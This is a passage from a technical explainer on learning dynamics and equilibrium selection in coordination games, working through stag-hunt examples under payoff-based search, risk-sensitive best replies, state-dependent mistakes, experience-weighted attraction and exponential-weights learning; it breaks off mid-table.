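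Which convention is selected also depends on whose earnings players can see. Weidenholzer reviews models, including some he developed with Carlos Alós-Ferrer, in which players stand in a circle and copy the highest earner in view. Suppose each player in Game B plays and sees only the two nearest neighbours. The middle of three stag hunters in a row earns 8, more than the 6 of any hare hunter. But the nearest hare hunters see only the stag hunter at the edge, who earns 4, so they do not switch, and mistakes favour hare in the long run. If players can see two places in each direction, the nearest hare hunters see the stag hunter who earns 8 and copy that player. Stag then spreads around the circle and is the selected convention if the population is large enough.

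### Searching until the payoff is good enough

Copying requires players to know what others earn. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents a learning rule that requires players to know only their own past actions and payoffs. One application is a wind farm, where the turbines affect one another's output in ways engineers do not fully understand, and no turbine has data on what the others are doing.

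Each player has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. The payoffs have to lie between 0 and 1, so the games need rescaling. If u is the payoff a player has just received, the rule is as follows:

- A content player repeats the benchmark action, except for a rare experiment with probability ε^c, where c is a constant larger than the number of players.
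- If the action and payoff both equal their benchmarks, a content player stays content.
- If either differs, the new action and payoff become the benchmarks. The player stays content with probability ε^(1−u) and otherwise becomes discontent.
- A discontent player takes a random action every round, makes the result the new benchmark, and becomes content with probability ε^(1−u).

A player is much more likely to accept a high payoff than a low one. When ε is 1%, the player accepts a payoff of 0.9 with probability 63% and a payoff of 0.1 with probability 1.6%.

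In Game A, dividing the payoffs by 7 keeps them below 1. Suppose the pair is content at the 1-1 equilibrium and one player experiments. Both payoffs drop to 0, and both players almost certainly become discontent. They then try random actions until they both accept their payoffs. The probability of settling at the 6-6 equilibrium is of order ε^(2/7), because each player's scaled payoff is 1/7 short of 1. For the 1-1 equilibrium, it is of order ε^(12/7), because each scaled payoff is 6/7 short.

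One experiment can also break up the 6-6 equilibrium, so both equilibria are equally easy to leave. The long-run shares depend on how easy each one is to enter, and their ratio is of order 1/ε^(10/7), or about 700 to 1 when ε is 1%. In adaptive play, by contrast, the payoffs at an equilibrium mattered only through their effect on the threshold.

Marden and colleagues prove that a state is stochastically stable if and only if every player is content, the benchmark actions produce the benchmark payoffs, and those actions maximise the sum of the players' payoffs. These actions need not form a Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total, the players would cooperate most of the time, even though each could gain by defecting.

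The theorem has one condition, which Marden and colleagues call interdependence. For any division of the players into two groups, and whatever actions the players are currently taking, one group must be able to change the payoff of someone in the other. Game A satisfies this condition, but Game B does not, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does.

This exception matters in Game B. Dividing the payoffs by 5 gives successful stag hunters 0.8 and hare hunters 0.6. If both players are content with hare and one tries stag, that player gets 0 and becomes discontent, but the other still gets 0.6 and stays content. The discontent player then searches while the other keeps hunting hare, and accepts hare with a probability of order ε^0.4 and stag with a probability of order ε, so the pair nearly always returns to hare.

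Two stag hunters have no such protection. If one experiments, the other's payoff drops to 0 and both become discontent. Either can then settle on hare alone. Adding up the exponents along the trees gives hare a stochastic potential 0.6 lower than stag's. Hare is therefore the stochastically stable outcome, even though two stag hunters would earn more in total.

A small change to the game reverses this. If a hare hunter got 2.9 instead of 3 when the other player hunted stag, each player would always affect the other's payoff. The theorem would then apply, and the rule would select stag in the limit, because players following it react to any change in payoff.

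Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, use more patient players, who have four moods. A content player experiments with probability ε and adopts a new action only if it pays more, with a probability that increases with the gain. If the payoff changes without an experiment, the player waits another round before reacting:

| Current mood | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff at benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
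|---|---|---|---|
| Content, not experimenting | watchful | content | hopeful |
| Watchful | discontent | content | hopeful |
| Hopeful | watchful | content | content, with a higher benchmark payoff |

A discontent player tries random actions and settles on one with a probability that increases with its payoff. Pradelski and Young compare this to commuting. A content commuter occasionally tries a new route and keeps it if it saves enough time. If the usual route gets worse for several days, the commuter tries all sorts of routes until one seems good enough.

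For games with generic payoffs and at least one pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), they show that play is at an efficient equilibrium in a high proportion of all rounds, wherever it starts, though it does not stay there permanently. If the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, the most common states are a compromise between a high total payoff and a small gain to anyone who deviates. This guarantee does not cover Game B either, because generic payoffs exclude exact ties.

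The two rules define success differently. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Pradelski and Young's players would both defect most of the time, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Both rules depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. In ordinary game theory, multiplying one player's payoffs by ten changes nothing, but here it makes that player quicker to accept good outcomes relative to the others. Pradelski and Young acknowledge that the learning process therefore involves an implicit comparison of one person's welfare with another's. This matters most when players disagree about which equilibrium is better, which they do not in Games A and B. Pradelski and Young intend their rule for engineers who can build it into a system, and do not claim that people behave this way.

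*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) studies a related rule in which a player's aspiration level is a fading average of past rewards, plus an occasional random shock. The player repeats an action while its reward is at least as high as the aspiration level, and otherwise experiments with a probability proportional to the shortfall. In the class of coordination games the paper covers, making aspirations adjust slowly enough can raise the share of time at the efficient outcome as high as desired.

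Their example is a stag hunt in which a lone hare hunter gets 2 and two hare hunters get 3 each. If one of two hare hunters tries stag, both earn less, so both may start searching. In Game B only the one who tries stag earns less, and the condition they use to rule out the inferior equilibrium fails. A hare hunter whose payoff never changes is a problem for all these rules, because nothing the other player does can prompt that hunter to search.

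### Best replies by players who like risk

Another approach keeps the best reply but changes how players value an uncertain payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, use the entropic risk measure, which gives a random payoff R the value

(1/r) log E[e^(rR)]

Here E is the expected value and r is the player's risk parameter. When r is close to zero, the value is approximately the average payoff plus r/2 times the variance. Players with positive r therefore like risk, players with negative r dislike it, and at r = 0 only the average matters.

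Suppose the opponent in Game B hunts stag with probability q. Hare is worth 3 for certain, and stag is worth (1/r) log(qe^(4r) + 1 − q). Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

q = (e^(3r) − 1) / (e^(4r) − 1)

As r approaches zero, this approaches the familiar 3/4. As r increases, it falls, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the payoff of 4. In a population of 100 where players revise one at a time and all mistakes are equally likely, the resistances are:

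| Risk parameter r | Threshold for stag | Mistakes from hare to stag | Mistakes from stag to hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | 97 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 55 | 46 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 36 | 65 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 14 | 87 |

The selected equilibrium changes where the threshold crosses one half. With x = e^r, this happens when x⁴ − 2x³ + 1 = 0. Apart from x = 1, the only positive solution is x ≈ 1.839, so r ≈ 0.61. When r is above this value, a large enough population selects stag.

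A player with r = 0.61 is so fond of risk that they are indifferent between a certain payoff of 3 and a coin flip for 4 or nothing, which averages only 2. The cutoff depends on the payoff units, so doubling every payoff would halve it.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. In symmetric two-action coordination games where one equilibrium pays more and the other action has the better worst case, the better-paying equilibrium is selected when r is above a single cutoff. The highest payoff in such a game is always at the Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so players who care mostly about the best possible result choose that equilibrium's action. Game A has no cutoff. Its action 1 pays more at its equilibrium and has a worst case no worse than the other action's, so it is selected at every value of r.

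The cutoff does depend on the kind of mistake. Under logit choice, which makes costly mistakes rarer, what matters is the average advantage of stag over all population mixes from 0% to 100%. For Game B, setting this average to zero gives

4r / (1 − e^(−4r)) = 1 + 3r

and the solution is r ≈ 0.90. At r = 0.75, then, a population with uniform mistakes settles on stag and one that uses logit choice settles on hare. In games with more than two actions, Mohammadi and colleagues show that sufficiently risk-seeking players select an equilibrium that meets a stronger version of payoff dominance, if one exists and the population is large enough. They prove this for uniform mistakes.

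All of this assumes that everyone in the population has the same attitude to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, November 2026) considers a population with two attitudes. In its example, 30% of the players are risk-seeking and the rest are risk-averse, and the population can split, with the risk-seeking players hunting stag and the risk-averse players hunting hare. The game is like Game B, except that two hare hunters get 2 each. The average payoff in the split population is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone hunts hare and 4 if everyone hunts stag.

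The same mixture does even worse in Game B. Suppose 30 of 100 players are risk-seeking (r = 2) and the other 70 are risk-averse (r = −0.5). The risk seekers hunt stag once at least 14 players do, but the risk-averse players wait until 90 do. So when only the 30 risk seekers hunt stag, every player is choosing a best reply given their own attitude to risk. The stag hunters average 1.2, and the whole population averages 2.46, less than the 3 that everyone would get from hunting hare.

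Mistakes favour this split:

- From all hare to the split takes 14 mistakes, and going back takes 17.
- From all stag to the split takes 11 mistakes, and going back takes 60.

The trees total 25 for the split state, 28 for hare and 74 for stag, so the split state is stochastically stable.

The November paper also examines how a planner could get such a population to select the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The intended application is artificial agents whose designers can set their attitude to risk. The planner has to change enough players by a large enough amount, and exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. In the Game B example, 80 of the 100 players must be risk seekers before stag is selected. Making the risk seekers bolder does not lower this number, because it depends on how many mistakes the remaining risk-averse players must make before they switch to stag.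 Changing nearly everyone also fails if their new risk parameter is below 0.61.

### What if the mistake rate varies?

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question the original selection results' assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every state. In their example, two players who both choose action 1 get 8 each, and two who both choose action 2 get 6 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Action 2 is risk-dominant, and rare uniform mistakes select it. But if mistakes are experiments, players who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to make them.

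If the mistake rate is ε in the basin of action 2 and ε^α in the basin of action 1, the selected equilibrium in a large population switches to action 1 when α is above 3/2.

In Game B, stag is selected if α is greater than 3. With a sample of 28, leaving hare takes 21 mistakes and leaving stag takes 7, so 7α must be greater than 21. This is demanding, because if hare hunters err once in a hundred rounds, stag hunters must err less than once in a million. If the mistake rate were instead ε raised to the power of the payoff at the current convention, it would be ε^4 at stag and ε^3 at hare. The exponents would then be 28 for leaving stag and 63 for leaving hare, so hare would still be selected.

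Making stag hunters more careful by a constant factor does not change the limit. If they err a thousand times less often than hare hunters, the powers of ε are still 7 and 21. But the factor can matter at a fixed mistake rate. If we count only the direct route between conventions, the probability of leaving stag is roughly (ε/1000)^7 and the probability of leaving hare is roughly ε^21. These are equal when ε is about 3%, and above that stag is harder to leave. So the limit may again be a poor guide to play with an ordinary amount of noise.

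Bergin and Lipman's theorem extends beyond their example to any learning process with finitely many states. For any long-run distribution that the process could have without mistakes, one can choose mistake rates that go to zero and lead to that distribution. Such rates can therefore select any strict equilibrium that is a resting point of the process, or any mixture of such equilibria. In Game B, for instance, if stag hunters err at a rate of kε³, the ratio of time at stag to time at hare is about 1/k^7, so a suitable k gives any ratio.

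One response is that some selection results are hard to overturn in practice. When 100 players copy the action with the higher average payoff, it takes 2 mistakes to reach the stag equilibrium and 21 to leave it. Noise would select hare instead only if mistakes at hare were rarer than ε^10.5, where ε is the probability of a mistake at stag.

Weidenholzer describes a similar argument by In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi about best replies on a circle, but their argument supports the risk-dominant equilibrium. If players in Game B interact only with their two nearest neighbours, a single hare hunter can convert the neighbours on both sides, and hare spreads from there. Returning to stag takes mistakes all around the circle. Making mistakes at stag rarer by raising their rate to a fixed power therefore cannot preserve stag once the population is large enough.

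Bergin and Lipman accept that all mistake rates might go to zero at the same speed, in which case the original results hold. But they argue that without an account of what mistakes are, there is no more reason to assume this than anything else. People might experiment less when their payoffs are high, which favours stag, or avoid errors that would greatly reduce their payoffs, which favours hare, as happens under logit choice. They might also make more errors in complicated situations. Anyone who predicts an outcome from rare mistakes therefore has to justify the pattern of mistakes or measure it, as some researchers have done in laboratory experiments.

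Mistake rates may also depend on experience. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Blume in which the mistake rate in a state falls quickly as the process visits that state more often. A state that players happen to visit often early on then becomes harder to leave, and more than one long-run outcome is possible.

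## Experience-weighted attraction learning: a simulation decided in the first rounds

Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) needs no separate assumption about how often people make mistakes. A player's own experience sets the chance of an unusual choice, so we can calculate how quickly the noise fades.

### The learning rule

*Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) combines two older families of learning rules. Reinforcement learners repeat actions that have earned high payoffs. Belief learners use past play to forecast the opponent's action and respond to that forecast. They differ mainly in how they treat forgone payoffs, meaning what a player would have earned from the actions they did not choose. Reinforcement learners ignore these payoffs, while belief learners count them in full.

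An EWA player keeps a score for each action, called its attraction (Q), and a discounted count of the rounds played so far, called experience (N). The starting attractions represent whatever inclinations the player brings to the game. A round has four steps:

1. The player chooses action 1 with probability e^(βQ₁) / (e^(βQ₁) + e^(βQ₂)), and otherwise chooses action 2.
2. The player sees the opponent's action and works out what each of their own actions earns against it.
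3. Experience becomes (1 − α)(1 − κ) × old N + 1.
4. Each attraction becomes [(1 − α) × old N × old Q + w × payoff] / new N, where w is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for the other one.

The choice rule is again logit, with attractions in place of expected payoffs and β as the choice sensitivity. For a given β, only the gap between the two attractions affects the choice probabilities. If β = 1 and action 2's attraction is 2.2 higher, the player chooses action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 10%.

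For most settings, N settles within a few rounds. The update then simplifies to

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + gain × w × payoff

where the gain, the weight on the newest observation, is 1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ). The forgetting rate α is the fraction of an old attraction that the player loses each round. At α = 0.1, half of it is gone in about seven rounds.

The parameter κ controls how far attractions add up payoffs rather than average them. If κ = 1, the gain is 1 and each new payoff is added in full, so attractions accumulate. If κ = 0, the gain is α and the attraction is a weighted average of old and new payoffs. For example, a player with α = 0.1 who earns 6 from an action in every round ends up with an attraction of 60 for that action if κ = 1, but only 6 if κ = 0. This affects behaviour strongly because the choice rule responds to the absolute gap between attractions.

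Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, the published version of their 2017 working paper, show which settings turn EWA into simpler rules:

| Learning rule | Settings | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | δ = 0 | favours actions that have paid well and ignores forgone payoffs |
| Best reply to the last round | α = 1, δ = 1, β → ∞ | assumes the opponent will repeat their last action |
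| Fictitious play | α = 0, κ = 0, δ = 1, β → ∞ | best-responds to the opponent's whole record |
| Weighted fictitious play | α between 0 and 1, κ = 0, δ = 1, β → ∞ | does the same but gives recent rounds more weight |
| Stochastic fictitious play | α = 0, κ = 0, δ = 1, finite β | makes a noisy response to the whole record |

It may seem odd that a rule with no explicit beliefs can reproduce fictitious play. But suppose an opponent in Game A has chosen action 1 once in four rounds. Action 1 would have earned 6 once and 0 three times, for an average of 1.5, and action 2 would have averaged 0.75. These are exactly the expected payoffs against an opponent who chooses action 1 a quarter of the time. An EWA player with δ = 1 and κ = 0 computes the same numbers without ever forming the forecast. (In fictitious play proper, where α = 0, N grows by one each round and the gain keeps shrinking, so the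 simplified update does not apply.)

Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ are mostly around one half, between the two families.

### The simulation

The 2017 paper by Pangallo and colleagues has four runs of Game A, all with α = 0.1 and β = 1. Two are deterministic. The players meet infinitely many times between updates, so each responds to the other's exact probabilities and luck plays no role. In one run, the row player starts with a 0.1 probability of choosing action 1 and the column player with 0.05, and they settle near the 1-1 equilibrium. In the other, they start at 0.3 and 0.4 and settle near 6-6. The threshold for action 1 is 1/7, or about 0.14, so both players start below it in the first run and above it in the second.

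The other two runs start from 0.1 and 0.05 again, but now the players update after every round, as real players would. Pangallo and colleagues base their conclusion about early luck on these two runs.

Two runs can illustrate how early luck takes a pair to 6-6, but they are too few to estimate how often it does. A pair that reaches 6-6 in 10% of runs could easily produce the same two results as one that reaches it in 70%.

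The main text of the published version leaves out the coordination runs. It illustrates noise with a cyclic game, in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, and says that in most cases noise only blurs the deterministic results. Game A started at 0.1 and 0.05 is an exception, because noise can change which equilibrium the players reach.

### Why the window closes

We can work out the mechanism by hand if δ = κ = 1, the baseline values in both versions of the paper. Let the gap be the attraction of action 2 minus the attraction of action 1. Each round, the player keeps 90% of the old gap, then adds 1 if the partner chose action 2 or subtracts 6 if the partner chose action 1.

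A starting probability of 0.1 means that the row player's gap is 2.2. If the partner keeps choosing action 2, the gap rises towards 10, where the 10% lost to forgetting exactly offsets the 1 added each round. The table shows the row player's position as long as both players have chosen action 2 in every earlier round:

| Round | Gap before the round | Chance that row chooses 1 | Row's chance next round if the partner chooses 1 now |
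|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 10% | 98% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.5% | 94% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 7 | 5.9 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 9 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 11 | 7.3 | 0.07% | 37% |
| 21 | 9.1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Resting point | 10 | 0.005% | 5% |

Deviations become rarer and have less effect. In round one, a single deviation by the partner makes the row player nearly certain to choose action 1 next. At the resting point, the same deviation raises that probability only to about 5%, and the row player will most likely choose action 2 again.

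A deviation pushes the other player past one half only if that player's gap is below 6.67. The row player's gap is below 6.67 for the first nine rounds, and the column player's, which starts larger, is below it for the first eight.

Suppose the row player happens to choose action 1 in round one while the column player chooses action 2. The column player's gap drops from 2.9 to −3.4, which makes action 1 97% likely in round two. But the row player has just seen a 2 and will probably go back to action 2, so the players most likely mismatch again, with their actions reversed. The row player has then seen a 1 and is 97% likely to choose action 1 in round three. The column player has seen one 1 and one 2 and is still 88% likely to choose it. They therefore meet at 6-6 in round three with probability 85%, and after that their gaps are about −9 and −8, so another slip by either player barely matters.

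At least one player chooses action 1 in round one with probability 14.5%, and at some point in the first eight rounds with probability 27%. Choosing it in the first few rounds nearly always leads to 6-6, but choosing it in round seven or eight often does not. Allowing for these late failures, the pair has about a one-in-four chance of reaching 6-6 through early luck, and more than half of that chance comes from the first round.

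Noise can produce an outcome that the deterministic run cannot, because the deterministic run averages over the column player's choices. Whether the column player chooses action 1 or 2 changes the row player's gap by 7. In the deterministic run, a 5% probability of action 1 therefore shifts the gap by only 0.35, too little to stop it from rising. In the noisy version, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the gap shifts by the full 7.

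The estimate depends heavily on the players' initial choice probabilities. If both players began with a 1% chance of choosing action 1, the window would last five rounds and the chance of any deviation during it would be less than 5%. The estimate also covers only early success. Every action always has some chance of being chosen, so a pair at 1-1 could still leave it much later. The process may therefore be strictly ergodic, even though it looks path-dependent in any run of ordinary length.

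### The same luck in Game B

As with Young's mistakes, we also need to check Game B, where the better equilibrium is not the safer one.

Two players with the same learning parameters as before start near hare, the row player hunting stag with probability 0.1 and the column player with probability 0.05. If the column player hunts stag in round one, the row player's gap in favour of hare falls only from 2.2 to 1.0, and the row player still hunts hare with probability 73%. Meanwhile, the column player has probably seen the row player hunt hare, which adds 3 to the column player's own gap in favour of hare and makes another attempt at stag very unlikely. To settle on stag, both players would have to hunt it together more than once while each is still unlikely to do so. The chance that early luck leads them to stag is well below one in 1,000.

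If the players instead start near stag, the row player hunts hare with a probability of 10% and the column player with a probability of 5%. If the column player hunts hare in round one, the row player's probability of hunting hare rises from 10% to 74%. If the row player does so, the column player's probability rises from 5% to 59%. One unlucky choice can therefore put the better equilibrium at risk, but only in the first two rounds.

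Early noise in EWA with δ = 1 favours 6-6 in Game A and hare in Game B, as rare mistakes do in adaptive play, because the gap between attractions responds only to payoff differences. In Game A, seeing a 1 moves the gap by 6 and seeing a 2 moves it by 1. In Game B, seeing a hare moves it by 3 and seeing a stag moves it by 1.

### Resting points that disappear

The published version emphasises a different route to the better equilibrium, which does not require luck. Pangallo and colleagues show that if players forget quickly enough or respond weakly enough to attractions, there may be no stable resting point near the inferior equilibrium. In that case, players who start there drift away and always end up near the better one. Pangallo and colleagues compare this outcome to the prediction of stochastic stability, but note that it comes from a completely different framework.

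If κ = δ = 1, the location of the resting points depends only on the ratio β/α. In Game A, the resting point near 1-1 exists only if β/α is above about 4.39. At 1-1, an imprecise player still chooses action 1 now and then, and each time the partner's gap moves by 6 in favour of action 1. Below the cutoff, this happens often enough that neither player can stay attached to action 2. The ratio in the simulation is 10, so its players can get stuck near 1-1. With β = 1, they could not get stuck there if they forgot more than about 23% of their attractions each round.

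Averaging has a similar effect. For other values of κ, we multiply β by the gain, and the ratio in the simulation becomes 1 + 9κ, which falls below the cutoff when κ is less than about 0.38. With full averaging (κ = 0), the gap in favour of action 2 would settle at no more than 1 even if the partner always chose action 2. The player would then choose action 1 at least 27% of the time, nearly twice the 1/7 needed to make action 1 the partner's best reply. Both players would end up choosing action 1 about 99.7% of the time, wherever they started. The lock-in in the 2017 simulation therefore depends on players adding up their payoffs.

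In Game B, however, the better equilibrium disappears. The resting point near stag exists only if β/α is above about 3.59, and below that every pair drifts towards hare. The quantity that Pangallo and colleagues use to predict which resting point will vanish explains why. They call it the dominance of action 1 and define it as (a + b − c − d)/4, where a and b are a player's payoffs from action 1 against actions 1 and 2, and c and d are the corresponding payoffs from action 2. In pure coordination games, it grows with the payoff advantage of the better equilibrium. But it is also half of action 1's average advantage against an opponent who chooses at random, so its sign determines which action is risk-dominant. It is 5/4 for action 1 in Game A and −1/2 for stag in Game B. The abstract's statement that EWA "may only converge to the Pareto-efficient equilibrium" is therefore true of some coordination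 games but does not describe a general tendency.

### When forgone payoffs count for less

All of this assumes δ = 1, in which case adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing because both attractions rise by the same amount. If δ is below 1, the payoff of the action a player chose gets more weight than the payoff of the other action, so the level of payoffs matters as well as the differences between them.

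Two players in Game B with no initial preference and β = κ = 1 have a one-in-four chance of both hunting stag in round one. If they do and δ = 1, each credits stag with 4 and hare with 3, so the gap is only 1 and each hunts stag again with probability 73%. If δ = 0, each credits stag with 4 and hare with 0, and the probability is 98%. Early coordination on stag is therefore much more likely to last if the players ignore the payoff they would have received from hunting hare.

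The same effect changes how firmly players hold on to each equilibrium once they have settled. With α = 0.1, the resting gaps in Game B are:

| Weight on forgone payoffs δ | Gap in favour of stag at the stag equilibrium | Gap in favour of hare at the hare equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 40 | 30 |

The hare column does not change with δ because a lone stag hunter earns 0, and any fraction of 0 is 0. At stag, the forgone payoff is 3, so giving it less weight makes stag look better by comparison. When δ is below 1/3, players hold on to stag more firmly than to hare. At δ = 1/2, near Camerer and Ho's typical estimates, hare still has the larger gap, but the difference is much smaller than at δ = 1.

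A low δ can also make it harder for players to find the better equilibrium. In Game A, when the partner deviates to action 1, a player who chose action 2 earns nothing and can learn only from the forgone 6. With δ = 0.5, the deviation moves the gap by 3 instead of 6, and the window in which it can push that player past one half shrinks from eight or nine rounds to one or two. With δ = 0, the player ignores the forgone 6. Neither player can then learn the value of action 1 until both choose it in the same round, and the chance of this in round one is 0.5%.

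Players who ignore forgone payoffs can settle on a combination of actions where neither is making a best reply. In Pangallo and colleagues' analysis of players who never forget, a pair can stay at such a combination if each player earns more than δ times what their other action would have earned.

Adding 2 to every payoff in Game A leaves the incentives unchanged, but two players who mismatch now get 2 each instead of 0. The player who chose action 2 could have had 8, but 2 exceeds 8δ if δ is below 1/4. The player who chose action 1 could have had 3, but 2 exceeds 3δ if δ is below 2/3. So when δ is below 1/4, the two can keep mismatching indefinitely. Similarly, in one of Pangallo and colleagues' examples, players in a prisoner's dilemma can keep cooperating if δ is below 2/3, because they give too little weight to what they would gain by defecting.

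### More than two players

*Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023) extends the analysis to people who play with their neighbours in a network. The model is deterministic and runs in continuous time, and each person can have their own forgetting rate, choice sensitivity and weight on forgone payoffs. Behaviour converges to a steady pattern from almost any starting point.

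If everyone is very forgetful or very imprecise, the only possible pattern is for all of them to favour the risk-dominant action. This is true for any network and any weight on forgone payoffs, even if everyone began with a strong preference for the efficient action. Forgetting wears down the initial preference, and imprecise people choose almost at random. The risk-dominant action is by definition the best reply to random choices, so everyone starts to lean towards it, and neighbours reinforce each other's leanings.

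Guo notes that in the stochastic stability literature, players also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, but under the opposite condition, when mistakes are extremely rare. When choices are very imprecise, players settle on it because they coordinate too poorly to make the efficient action worth the risk.

In Guo's two-player stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both make the efficient choice and 2 if both make the safe choice. If they choose differently, the player who made the efficient choice gets −2 and the other gets 1. Both players count forgone payoffs in full. With a forgetting rate of 0.5 and a choice sensitivity of 1, there are two stable patterns, and the starting attractions determine which one the players reach. With a forgetting rate of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, only one remains, in which each player makes the safe choice about 76% of the time. Guo's theorem requires the safe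 choice to have a strictly higher payoff when the other player also makes it. Game B just misses this condition, but its stag resting point disappears in the same pattern.

People with long memories or precise choices remain influenced by where they started. Guo proves that if the payoffs from mismatching are not too negative, every strict pure Nash equilibrium of the network game has a stable pattern arbitrarily close to it, which people reach from some initial attractions. When people pay less attention to forgone payoffs, there can also be stable patterns that are not equilibria, as in the mismatched pair above.

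Between these extremes, a little forgetfulness in the right place can preserve more variety than none. In one of Guo's examples, six people are connected in a network, and each will choose the efficient action only if more than 70% of their neighbours' choices are efficient. When everyone has a good memory, there are two stable patterns, one where everyone chooses the efficient action and one where everyone plays safe. If one person in the middle becomes very forgetful, a third pattern appears, where that person and two neighbours mostly play safe and the other three choose the efficient action.

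The forgetful person makes this possible by choosing the efficient action 18% of the time. The person next to them has two other neighbours who always choose it, so the average share of neighbours choosing it is 2.18 out of 3, or 73%, just above the threshold. If the forgetful person had always played safe, the share would have been 67% and the efficient group would have collapsed.

In Guo's analysis, when two actions are equally good and all players begin almost indifferent, a weighted average of their initial attraction gaps determines which action the group settles on. Players who forget slowly or have influential neighbours get more weight. Greater choice sensitivity also adds weight if players count forgone payoffs in full. If two players forget at the same rate but one is four times as sensitive as the other, the more sensitive player's initial gap counts twice as much.

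### Would players evolve to be less noisy?

So far the players' amount of noise has been fixed. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) lets it evolve. Natural selection often favours ever more sensitive learners in prisoner's dilemmas, but not in many other games, even though such learners are better at spotting which action has the higher payoff.

Their main model uses a simpler rule than EWA, called introspection dynamics. In each step, one of two players compares their current payoff with what the other action would earn against the partner's current action. The probability of switching rises with the gain from doing so, and the sensitivity β determines how steeply. Players keep no running score, so they don't become less likely to leave an equilibrium the longer they stay there, and where they start doesn't affect the share of time they spend at each outcome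 in the long run. When both players are equally sensitive, these shares are the same as for the pair of logit players described earlier, who spend 81% of their time at hare in Game B when β = 1.

Couto and colleagues then treat β as an inherited trait. Players meet many others, learn for a long time with each, and have more offspring if their average payoff is higher. Small mutations change β from one generation to the next.

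Noise can benefit a player in the snowdrift game, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other and prefers the equilibrium where the other cooperates. In Couto and colleagues' example, the noisy player has a sensitivity of 2 and the other has 16. At the equilibrium that is worse for the noisy player, they earn only 0.1 and would lose it by defecting, so they defect 45% of the time when revising their action. The sensitive player responds by cooperating, which moves the pair to the equilibrium the noisy player prefers. There, the noisy player would lose 0.5 by deviating, so they do so only 27% of the time when revising. The noisy player therefore spends more time at their preferred equilibrium and earns more than the sensitive one. In many snowdrift games, sensitivity stops rising at a finite value.

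In some stag hunts, the population splits into groups with different sensitivities. Game B shows why higher sensitivity, β, need not be better in such games, even when both players have the same β. If they choose at random, they earn 2.5 each on average. If they are extremely sensitive, they both play hare nearly all the time and earn 3. They do best at a β of about 1.5, where occasional periods when both play stag slightly more than make up for the mismatches, but they still earn only 3.015.

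## Learning without forgetting: permanent lock-in

In the EWA simulation of Game A, forgetting kept the gap between the two attractions from growing above 10, so a player stuck at the inferior equilibrium always had a small chance of choosing action 1. If players forget nothing, the gap can grow without limit. For several learning rules without forgetting, there are proofs that play or beliefs settle permanently at one equilibrium, which can be the inferior one.

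### Exponential weights

The exponential weights algorithm is a standard machine-learning method for choosing repeatedly from the same set of options. Each player gives every action a positive starting weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by e^(η × payoff), where the payoff is what the action earned or would have earned and η is the learning rate. The algorithm is EWA with α = 0, κ = 1 and δ = 1, with η as the choice sensitivity β.

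In *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024) study what they call strong coordination games, in which each player gets a positive payoff if everyone chooses the same action and 0 otherwise. They prove that play converges with probability one to a strict equilibrium, and that after some round nobody deviates again. This holds for any fixed learning rates, which can differ between players, and for any starting strategies that give every action a positive probability.

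Game A is a strong coordination game, but Game B is not, because a lone hare hunter gets 3. The theorem still covers Game B because exponential weights depend only on payoff differences, and these are the same in Game B as in a pure coordination game.

Players can stop deviating forever, even though every action keeps a positive probability in every round, because the probability of a deviation falls fast enough. Suppose η = 1 and both players in Game A keep choosing action 2. Each round multiplies the weight of action 2 by e (about 2.7) and leaves the weight of action 1 unchanged, so the odds of a deviation shrink by the same factor. The deviation probabilities therefore have a finite sum over all future rounds, and there is a positive probability that neither player ever deviates.

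The rest of the proof has two steps. First, whenever the probability of playing a given strict equilibrium in the next round is above some fixed level, say 1%, the players have at least a fixed chance of playing it for ever from then on. If this happens infinitely often, they eventually lock in. So either they lock in at that equilibrium or its probability falls to zero.

Second, the probabilities of all the equilibria cannot fall to zero together. With two players and two actions, the players would have to become nearly certain to mismatch, with one choosing action 1 and the other action 2. But the first player would then see action 2 in almost every round and come to favour it. For three or more players, D'Andrea and colleagues show that the reciprocal of the most likely equilibrium's probability does not rise on average once it is large, so it cannot go to infinity.

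### Game A from the same poor start

D'Andrea and colleagues do not work through Game A, but we can put its numbers into their formula. Let the row player start with a 0.1 probability of choosing action 1 and the column player with 0.05, as in the EWA simulation, and set η = 1. The probability that both choose action 2 in every round is the product, over t = 0, 1, 2, …, of

1 / [(1 + (0.1/0.9)e^(−t)) × (1 + (0.05/0.95)e^(−t))]

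| Round | Chance that both choose 2, if they always have so far | Chance that both have chosen 2 up to and including this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
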